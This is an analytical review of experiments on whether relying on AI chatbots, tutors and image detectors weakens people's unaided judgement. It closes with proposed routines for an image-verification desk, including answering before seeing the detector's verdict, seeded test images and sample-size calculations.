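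The decline after chatbot use was almost entirely in people's ability to spot fakes. How it affected discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) depends on how accurate they were at the start. If they caught 75% of the fakes and recognised 75% of the real items at week 0, the estimated changes would bring those rates to 49% and 72% at week 4. Their d′ would fall from about 1.35 to 0.56 and their c would rise from 0 to about 0.30, meaning they had become worse at telling fakes from real items and more inclined to say "real".

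Under the standard formulas, whenever people miss more fakes and their false alarms stay constant, d′ falls and c rises by half as much. If only their leaning had changed, people would have recognised about 91% of real items instead of 75%. The interval for real items extends only to about 84%, so a change in leaning alone would not explain the result.

That conclusion depends on the assumed starting point. If people had already recognised 90% of real items at week 0, a greater tendency to call items real would have been enough to raise this to about 98%, which is within the margin of error. In that case, they might not have lost any ability to tell real items from fake ones.

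Rani and colleagues suggest that people who learned to trust the chatbot became less vigilant about suspicious claims. These people might still have their skill but call a third of the items real without examining them. If they started at 75% accuracy on both real and fake items, they would then catch 50% of the fakes and recognise about 83% of the real items, which is only just consistent with the data.

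Harder fakes in week 4 would explain the pattern more simply, because they would lower the share of fakes caught without affecting judgments of real items.

### Conversations that went with better or worse judgement

Rani and colleagues also looked for chatbot behaviours associated with better judgement of fakes. They used a language model to sort the conversations into 21 overlapping categories, such as asking guiding questions or pointing out flaws in an image, and correlated each category with people's accuracy.

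Guiding questions had the most favourable pattern, as they correlated with higher accuracy both before chatbot use (r = 0.46) and after it (r = 0.29). Accuracy before chatbot use tended to be lower when the chatbot gave away the answer at the start (r = −0.31) or compared claims with known facts (r = −0.40). Accuracy afterwards tended to be lower when the chatbot asked people how confident they were (r = −0.42).

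Pointing out image flaws correlated only weakly with higher accuracy, both during the conversation (r = 0.23) and afterwards (r = 0.18), and neither correlation was statistically significant. The strongest correlation was between playing devil's advocate and much lower accuracy while people were using the chatbot (r = −0.56), but only six cases involved it.

These findings are exploratory. The correlations appear to rest on 48 cases, based on the percentages in the paper. With 21 categories and three measures of accuracy, a few correlations would probably be statistically significant by chance. The correlation between guiding questions and later accuracy is only just significant (p = 0.047).

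The researchers also did not assign the chatbot's behaviour at random. It responded to what people said, and its task was to persuade those who were wrong and reassure those who were right. Somebody who had spotted a fake might therefore get a different conversation from somebody who had missed it. People's good judgement could have led the chatbot to ask guiding questions, rather than the questions improving their judgement. The correlations with accuracy before chatbot use are especially open to this explanation.

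People's own accounts are similarly hard to interpret. The researchers sorted participants into five types, including 18 "progressive learners", who came to feel the AI had taught them something, and 14 "dependency developers", who became more passive. But they use the same participant's remark about having been "fairly passive" to illustrate both the dependency developers and the "growing skeptics", who had supposedly distanced themselves from the AI. The boundaries between the types seem too loose to support firm conclusions about how many people became dependent.

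Much of the chatbot's success came from looking things up, which may have limited what it could teach people about images. In a preliminary test, the version used in the experiment was right 100% of the time with both web search and the picture, 79% with search but no picture, and 43% with the picture but no search. One participant said it had taught them to cross-check sources, while another said they had learned little about examining the images. If people could not search the web during the unaided tests, they could not have applied the lesson about sources.

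### A protocol for finding out what practice leaves behind

Trattner proposes an experiment that would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would test all participants without AI, then randomly assign them to four groups. The first would see the AI's verdict and explanation before judging each claim. The second would see the evidence and judge each claim before getting the same verdict and explanation. The third would check similar claims without AI, and the fourth would spend the time on something unrelated.

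One or two weeks later, all participants would judge new claims without AI. Comparing each kind of AI practice with both unaided practice and no practice would give its epistemic transfer effect (ETE). Different participants would see the same sets of claims at different stages, to balance out differences in difficulty.

The protocol also lets researchers switch the AI on and off at random just after practice to measure the tool-removal cost (TRC). This test gives people more practice, which could affect how they do later, so Trattner suggests giving it to only a random subset of each group.

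A study of health claims, which Trattner uses as an illustration, followed part of this plan. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to practise on ten claims with an AI that gave its verdict first, an AI that gave the evidence first, or sources instead of AI. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned and judged 16 new claims without AI, using cards that summarised evidence.

People who had seen the evidence first did no better than people who had seen the verdict first, and may have done worse. Their odds of answering correctly were about 21% lower, with a confidence interval from 38% lower to almost no difference. If the verdict-first group were right 70% of the time, the evidence-first group would be right about 65% of the time at those odds. The data were too uncertain to show that the two groups were within five points of each other.

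This result casts some doubt on the idea that making people judge first protects their skill. However, the groups also differed in how they could revise their answers and how much feedback they saw, so the order of evidence and verdict may not explain the result.

Immediately after practice, both AI groups judged four claims with the AI and then four without it. Without the AI, accuracy dropped from 89% to 69% in the verdict-first group and from 92% to 64% in the evidence-first group. The unaided claims always came second, so tiredness or the earlier claims could have contributed to the drops. Even if the order had no effect, the drops would measure TRC, not lost skill.

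The study could not show whether anyone's skill rose or fell in absolute terms, because it had no group that did an unrelated task and it used a fixed set of claims at each stage. Trattner leaves the study's wider results to a separate paper, and the illustration does not compare either AI group with the people who practised on sources. That comparison would be the most direct evidence of whether people learned less because they used AI.

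*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a follow-up, suggests why a very accurate assistant might teach people little. Someone who trusts it can copy its verdict and so get no practice at examining the evidence. The theory predicts that people who believe the assistant makes mistakes will check more often and retain more, even if it never makes one. Their advantage should disappear if the task forces everyone to check.

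So far Trattner has only simulated these effects, for practice in which a correct explanation follows every claim. The theory would fit the news experiment, where the chatbot was highly reliable and people's expressions of agreement with it rose from 21% to 28.5% on the researchers' measure. But it is also sensible to agree more often with a source that keeps being right, so the increase does not by itself show that people had stopped thinking.

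### Taking AI away in other tasks

Randomised experiments on other tasks have included a comparison group, which the news experiment lacked. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), some people worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 available and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. People could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

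| Experiment | Solved after losing AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could meet that threshold by asking for the answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, so more weak performers probably remained in the AI group. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken at the start without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

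In all three experiments, the extra skipping was about half as large as the shortfall in problems solved, although the difference in skipping was not significant in the second. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect less willingness to try rather than a loss of ability. Less willingness to try would still be a serious problem for an organisation relying on a reviewer.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who said they asked for hints and 89% for those who said they didn't use it. The groups started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in motivation. Using a detector that only gives a verdict is more like asking for an answer than asking for a hint.

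Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, after sessions of about 15 minutes, so they do not know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Evidence from chess training suggests that some effects can last longer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes training in which people who could use AI whenever they wanted learned less, and the gap remained weeks after the training ended.

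Trattner also cites a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After taking up AI, students scored higher on homework but lower on exams taken without it. Thirty months is closer to the time in which people might lose or fail to develop a professional skill. However, the researchers did not randomly assign students to use AI, so the estimate depends on how well they accounted for other differences.

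A logic-puzzle experiment shows that AI can reduce how much people improve without making them worse. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, analysed results from 124 people who ordered six objects according to a set of rules. Everyone worked without AI at the beginning and end. In the middle, one group still had no AI, while two others could spend points to have it reveal an object's position. Each reveal took more points in one of these groups than in the other.

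All three groups improved. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. In the final test, the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked without AI.

The evidence for a smaller gain in speed and accuracy combined is weak. Wu and colleagues used a one-sided test and a lenient threshold of p < 0.10, and an ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.20. But 33 of the 82 people who could have asked for help never did, which would make any effect of using it harder to detect.

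People who spent more of the middle stage working independently improved more, but the number of times they asked for help did not predict improvement once the researchers accounted for initial ability. This is only a correlation, because people chose how long to try alone. In an earlier experiment with similar puzzles (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), heavy AI users did worse than comparable peers, while light users did about as well as people who used no AI.

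Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, found no such decline. They had 189 people play a game of intercepting moving targets, some worth more points than others. For some players, an AI suggested where to click next. Among players who had the AI for the first eight minutes, scores fell when it was removed, but their scores over the next eight minutes did not differ significantly from those of players who had never had it.

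The researchers found no harm in this short experiment, but that does not prove that the AI had no effect on learning. Each group had only about 48 people, and the researchers did not test whether the groups were similar enough to count as equivalent. The test statistics printed for some key comparisons also do not match their p-values.

The difference between the tasks may also matter. Players with AI still had to watch the targets and click in the right place, so they kept practising much of the skill. People who asked GPT-5 for the answer to a fraction problem could skip the whole calculation. Karny and colleagues suggest that their game gave people less reason to hand over their thinking because it relied on quick perceptual decisions, and they expect more over-reliance in tasks that need strategy.

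### The missing experiment with an image detector

No one appears to have published an experiment in which researchers gave people an image detector, took it away and compared their judgement of new images with that of people who had never used it. The experiments with real and imaginary detectors showed how verdicts influence people who can see them, but did not test how well those people judge images alone afterwards.

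An older experiment on fake hotel reviews came fairly close to testing this. In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), people judged ten reviews, studied ten others with the right answers and an AI's predictions and explanations, and then judged again without that help. But the second test repeated the original ten reviews and reminded people of their earlier answers, so it could not show how well they would judge new ones. Reviews are also text, so judging them does not test the visual skill needed to judge images.

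The experiments on other tasks are only a rough guide to what would happen with images. Noticing that a face looks odd is more like the interception game, while working out whether a picture fits its headline is more like the reading problems. If that comparison holds, the habit of reasoning about a picture would weaken most, as the study of airline pilots also suggested.

A detector can also remove more practice than the game's AI did, and professional reviewers may use one every day for years. The effects on them could be larger than those seen in 15 minutes, or smaller if they regularly have to judge difficult images themselves.

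## Ways of using detectors that keep human judgement practised

Employers can decide when reviewers see a detector's verdict, what explanation comes with it, and how often people work without it. Some of these choices have improved later unaided performance in experiments, but rarely in those using images. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, says there is no established remedy for deskilling yet. Practice also takes time, so an employer first has to decide whether the skill is worth keeping.

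### Which skills to keep

Some skills become unnecessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of the complications. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* that he can no longer read a map and doesn't mind. The information scientist Kevin Crowston hopes people will think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to hand over.

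This argument is strongest for skills that take a long time to learn and soon go out of date. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 readers studied 3,000 cases, and their accuracy rose only from 68.0% to 71.2%. AI assistance then immediately raised it to 75.8%. Skill at spotting fakes also goes out of date as the fakes change, so a newsroom might reasonably spend the training time phoning photographers instead.

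The opposing argument is that whoever has to catch a tool's mistakes needs the skill that the tool replaces. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that people with strong skills are better at recognising and overriding AI errors. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) say in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that learning still matters because generative AI is fallible and its users must check its output. To catch a wrong verdict of "genuine" by eye, a reviewer has to recognise that the picture is fake, which is the same task the detector was given.

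A trial at the AI company Anthropic, which Lenharo describes, supports this argument. Researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and they did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. The quiz tested what they had just learned, so it is evidence of never-skilling rather than of lost expertise. Lenharo also describes a group of accountants who lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

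In Chehade's example, surgeons could safely stop learning to open the abdomen only once keyhole surgery could deal with its own complications. Image detectors are not yet reliable enough for people to stop practising their own judgement, since some fail to catch nearly every fake that has been through social media. A second detector would help only if it failed on different images, but the chatbots that Tan and colleagues tested tended to fail on the same ones.

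But people can also catch a detector's mistakes without a trained eye, by finding another photograph of the same place, asking who took the picture, or sending an engineer to the bridge. Those habits are probably the most important to keep, because they do not depend on how realistic the fakes are. Visual skill is worth maintaining where people still catch fakes that the software misses, as they did with home videos. A newsroom has little reason to practise spotting StyleGAN faces if its detector recognises them reliably.

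Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians should remain accountable for treatment decisions even where AI is better at diagnosis, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Their reason is that somebody has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. An editor could similarly let software judge whether a picture is fake but still decide whether to print it. To decide well, the editor would need to know how often the detector is wrong about pictures of that kind, so someone would have to keep measuring its error rate.

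### Answering before seeing the verdict

The simplest safeguard is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the detector's. Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatrist whom AAMC interviewed, advises everyone to "do the work first, consult AI second."

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn more this way. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutritional fact came up in three questions: one to test what people already knew, one for practice and one to test what they had learned. For some facts, people practised with a simulated AI. For others, they practised alone and were told only whether they were right. Separate experiments tested three kinds of AI help.

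The researchers measured improvement as the share of the possible gain that people achieved. Someone who rose from 60% to 70% would score 0.25, because they gained 10 of the 40 points available.

| Help during practice | Gain while using AI | Later gain without AI | Later gain after practising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
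| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Answering first helped people correct their answers during practice, but they learned no more than when they practised alone. In the same experiment, they learned much more (0.35) when they practised without AI and then got the same explanations as feedback on whether they were right. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may examine feedback more carefully than optional advice. A detector's verdict is closer to optional advice, since it may be wrong. Reviewers might therefore learn more by practising on images whose true origin the organisation knows.

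The experiment may be weak evidence about visual skill, though. It gave people one practice question per fact and tested them within minutes, while students needed hundreds of X-rays to learn to spot hip fractures. Those students did answer first and then received reliable feedback.

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion may still make people less likely to follow wrong advice. Earlier research cited by Gajos and Mamykina found this effect, but Buçinca and colleagues did not. In their experiment, people who answered first followed 59% of the AI's wrong suggestions, compared with 58% for people who saw the suggestion and an ordinary explanation at the start. Those who answered first also felt less competent and less free in their choices than people who saw a similar explanation at the start, so a busy newsroom may not keep the procedure for long.

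The method also produces a useful record of what each reviewer thought before seeing the verdict. People might make careless first guesses if they know help is coming. Gajos and Mamykina found no sign of this, but their participants did not know which questions would come with help. An employer could keep reviewers similarly unsure by showing the verdict for only some images, chosen at random.

Software can also show evidence before its answer. For a photograph, the evidence might be earlier copies, a map of the place or the weather that day. Trattner tested this order directly in a study of health claims and found no benefit for later unaided judgement. Trattner also notes that requiring an initial judgement does not prove that anyone read the evidence, and that extra steps take time whether or not they teach anything.

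### Explanations that leave some work to the reviewer

People learned most from Gajos and Mamykina's simulated AI when it gave an explanation but no recommendation. They might read that avocados are a significant source of fat, for instance, and then have to work out which meal contained more. They learned about as much this way as from full feedback, and the result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. Leaving out the recommendation did not seem to make people less accurate while they were using the AI.

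A detector could do something similar by asking the reviewer to compare the shadows of two lamp posts, without giving a score. But if it highlighted details only in pictures it suspected were fake, the highlights would reveal its verdict, so it would have to ask equally pointed questions about genuine photographs. The explanations in the experiment were also always correct, so it is unclear how people would cope with misleading ones. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from this method than others (0.39 against 0.26).

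Withholding the verdict altogether would be hard to justify when an editor has minutes to decide. Buçinca and colleagues tested a compromise in which people get a recommendation with a "contrastive" explanation of why it differs from the answer they would probably have given. The usual "unilateral" explanation only gives reasons for the AI's choice.

Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates, and in the contrastive explanation it added that many people would choose resistance training, which builds muscle better but does less for flexibility. The researchers had trained a model on ordinary people's choices to predict this mistake.

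Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 with or without AI, then five more alone. After adjustment for starting scores, people who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% of the last five tasks right, compared with 39% for those who had seen unilateral explanations and 32% for those who had never had AI. The eight-point difference between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a correct answer per person.

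The comparison with people who had no AI probably makes the AI groups look better than they were. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% during the middle stage, but only from the groups with AI, so more weak performers may have remained in the group without it. This does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation, because both groups had AI.

Contrastive explanations did not make people better at resisting the AI's errors. People who saw them followed 58% of its wrong suggestions, the same share as people who saw unilateral explanations. The AI was right about 71% of the time, but people using it with contrastive explanations were right only 56% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. The final test came straight after the practice, so the experiment does not show whether the extra learning lasted.

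In a contrastive explanation of a flagged portrait, the user might read that most people would accept the picture because the skin looks natural, but that the earrings do not match. This would be a false account of a detector that relies on texture too fine for people to see. The developer would need a second program to find visible clues, and those clues might have nothing to do with why the detector flagged the picture.

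### Tutors that give hints

Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tutors with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the experiment was in Turkey. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other gave hints instead of answers, following instructions teachers had helped write.

Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, and those with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The hints largely prevented this harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the hint-giving tutor scored no higher on the test than students who had practised alone. In Trattner's terms, the tool-removal cost was large and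 the epistemic transfer effect, compared with unaided practice, was close to zero.

Another limitation of a hint-giving tutor for images is that nobody can give it the correct answer for a suspicious picture that has just arrived. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the developers supplied the mathematics tutor with the correct solutions so that it would not mislead students. The method therefore suits training on images of known origin, where the mathematics result suggests it would avoid harm rather than speed up learning.

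### Trainees who learn with AI

Trainee radiologists are a closer comparison to image reviewers. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight of them to score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays, some with AI and some without. With AI, the trainees made smaller errors and agreed with each other more. Savardi and colleagues call this upskilling, but they measured it while the AI was available and did not test the trainees alone afterwards.

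The residents caught the AI's large errors better than its moderate ones. When the AI was wrong by two to three points on a scale from 0 to 18, their own errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. Beyond three points, their errors levelled off or shrank. Similarly, a reviewer might reject a detector's absurd verdict but accept a plausible mistake. Unlike the people in Buçinca's experiment, most residents preferred to see the AI's answer after forming their own.

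One trial did include a delayed test without AI. In *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture*, researchers randomly divided students into two groups. Everyone judged 100 X-rays at the start and another 100 two weeks later. In between, one group also judged 100 X-rays on which AI heat maps marked possible fractures. That group improved significantly, especially the students who had started with low scores, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*. The other group had no practice in between, so the improvement may have come from the heat maps or simply from judging 100 more X-rays.

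The same review describes a trial with chest X-rays in which AI made no significant difference, but those students practised on only 15 cases. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial, in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with AI scored 52 out of 100 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. AI may therefore be a reasonable substitute when a small desk cannot afford an expert teacher, though 12 residents in three groups are too few for us to be confident.

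Detectors' mistakes could also be used for teaching. *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource* describes a 90-minute class in which residents see an AI system give different readings of the same thyroid nodule from two angles, and work through the discrepancy. A newsroom could easily do something similar by running a fake through its detector before and after compressing it. That would teach reviewers when to distrust the detector, which is useful even if they never get better at spotting fakes.

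Hospitals are starting to control when trainees get these tools. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. These measures are a sensible precaution against never-skilling, but the trials above suggest that keeping AI away from beginners could also deprive them of a useful way to learn.

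### Regular work without the detector

Airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months, and Wachter cites this as a model for medicine. He suggests that AI tools should periodically test or coach their users instead of only producing answers. The best evidence that this kind of practice preserves a visual skill is the elbow X-ray trial, where judging 20 images every two months, perhaps half an hour's work each time, seemed to be enough.

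Working without AI some of the time may not be enough by itself to maintain skill, but the evidence conflicts. The doctors in Poland and Yokohama all kept doing many colonoscopies without AI, yet detection fell only in Poland.

It also matters which pictures reviewers judge unaided. Natali and colleagues point out that trainees normally build skill by taking on progressively harder cases under supervision, and that AI can deprive them of this experience. An employer who set aside only easy or unimportant pictures for unaided work would give reviewers the least useful practice. Including harder pictures need not reduce accuracy, because the detector can run in the background and show its result after the reviewer has answered. The main drawback is the extra time this takes.

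### Test images in the workload

Reviewers who seldom see fakes or get feedback could practise on test images, as airport screeners do. Baggage scanners can add a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real suitcase, then show whether the screener spotted it. An image desk could add fakes of known origin to its queue, provided the software removes them before anyone can publish them.

These seeded images would give people the feedback they seemed to need in the mammogram and nutrition experiments, and would also measure their performance under working conditions. No published experiment appears to have tested whether seeded images preserve people's ability to judge authenticity.

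Fakes would still be rare after adding a few seeds. The moderator in the earlier example saw about three fakes among 500 images a day. Two seeded fakes a day would bring the total to five, or 1% of the images, and people miss many targets at that rate. To find out whether a reviewer lacks skill or is just not expecting fakes, the employer could occasionally give them a short test in which half the images are fake. A reviewer who does well on the test but misses seeds in the queue probably still has the skill.

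The test should also match the purpose. Seeded items without a verdict measure unaided performance, while those with a deliberately wrong verdict measure how often reviewers override the detector's errors, the *r* in the formula for joint accuracy. Trattner recommends including both right and wrong advice and reporting the results for each separately. Reviewers should know in advance that the desk uses such tests, or they may feel tricked and stop trusting the detector even when it is right.

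### An illustrative week at an image-verification desk

Suppose a desk has six reviewers. For every picture, each reviewer records "real" or "fake" and a brief reason before the software shows the detector's verdict. Each reviewer's queue also includes 20 test images a week, ten fake and ten genuine, mixed in with the rest. After each test image, the software shows the right answer and, for a fake, marks any visible sign. At about a minute each, the test images take each reviewer 20 minutes a week. On Fridays, the desk spends another 20 minutes discussing fakes from new generators and any mistakes the detector made that week.

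One person's score from a single week is almost useless for checking whether the desk's hit rate on seeded fakes has fallen from 80% to 70%. Someone whose true hit rate is still 80% will catch seven or fewer out of ten in about a third of weeks by chance.

A standard formula gives the number of fakes needed in each of the two periods being compared:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

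Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for a real change to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% probability of noticing a real change of this size. For a fall from 80% to 70%, n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290.

| Fall in hit rate | Fakes needed in each period | Time per period, one reviewer | Time per period, whole desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | about 80 | 8 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks |
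| 80% to 70% | about 290 | 29 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 | 109 weeks | 18 weeks |

The desk can detect a ten-point fall in its overall score by comparing two five-week periods, perhaps six months apart. Detecting the same fall in one reviewer's score would take more than a year of testing. Individual scores are therefore useful as feedback but a poor basis for deciding whose skill has declined.

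These numbers assume that the answers are largely independent. If all six reviewers judged the same ten fakes each week, one hard image could lower everyone's score, and the 60 answers would give only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones. The desk should assign each reviewer different images at random. A pool of 300 fakes is enough if each goes to one reviewer in the first period and a different reviewer in the second, which also makes the two periods equally difficult. Reviewers would have to avoid discussing the images until the second period ended. The desk should score fakes from newer generators separately because they may be harder.

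The genuine seeds show whether a fall in hits reflects lost ability. Suppose reviewers wrongly flagged 20% of genuine photographs in the first period. If they still flag 20% when their hit rate falls to 70%, their d′ has dropped from about 1.68 to 1.37, and they need more practice with feedback. If they now flag only about 12%, their d′ has hardly changed and they have just become more willing to say "real". Telling 20% from 12% takes about 325 genuine photographs in each period, so the desk would need five or six weeks of seeds.
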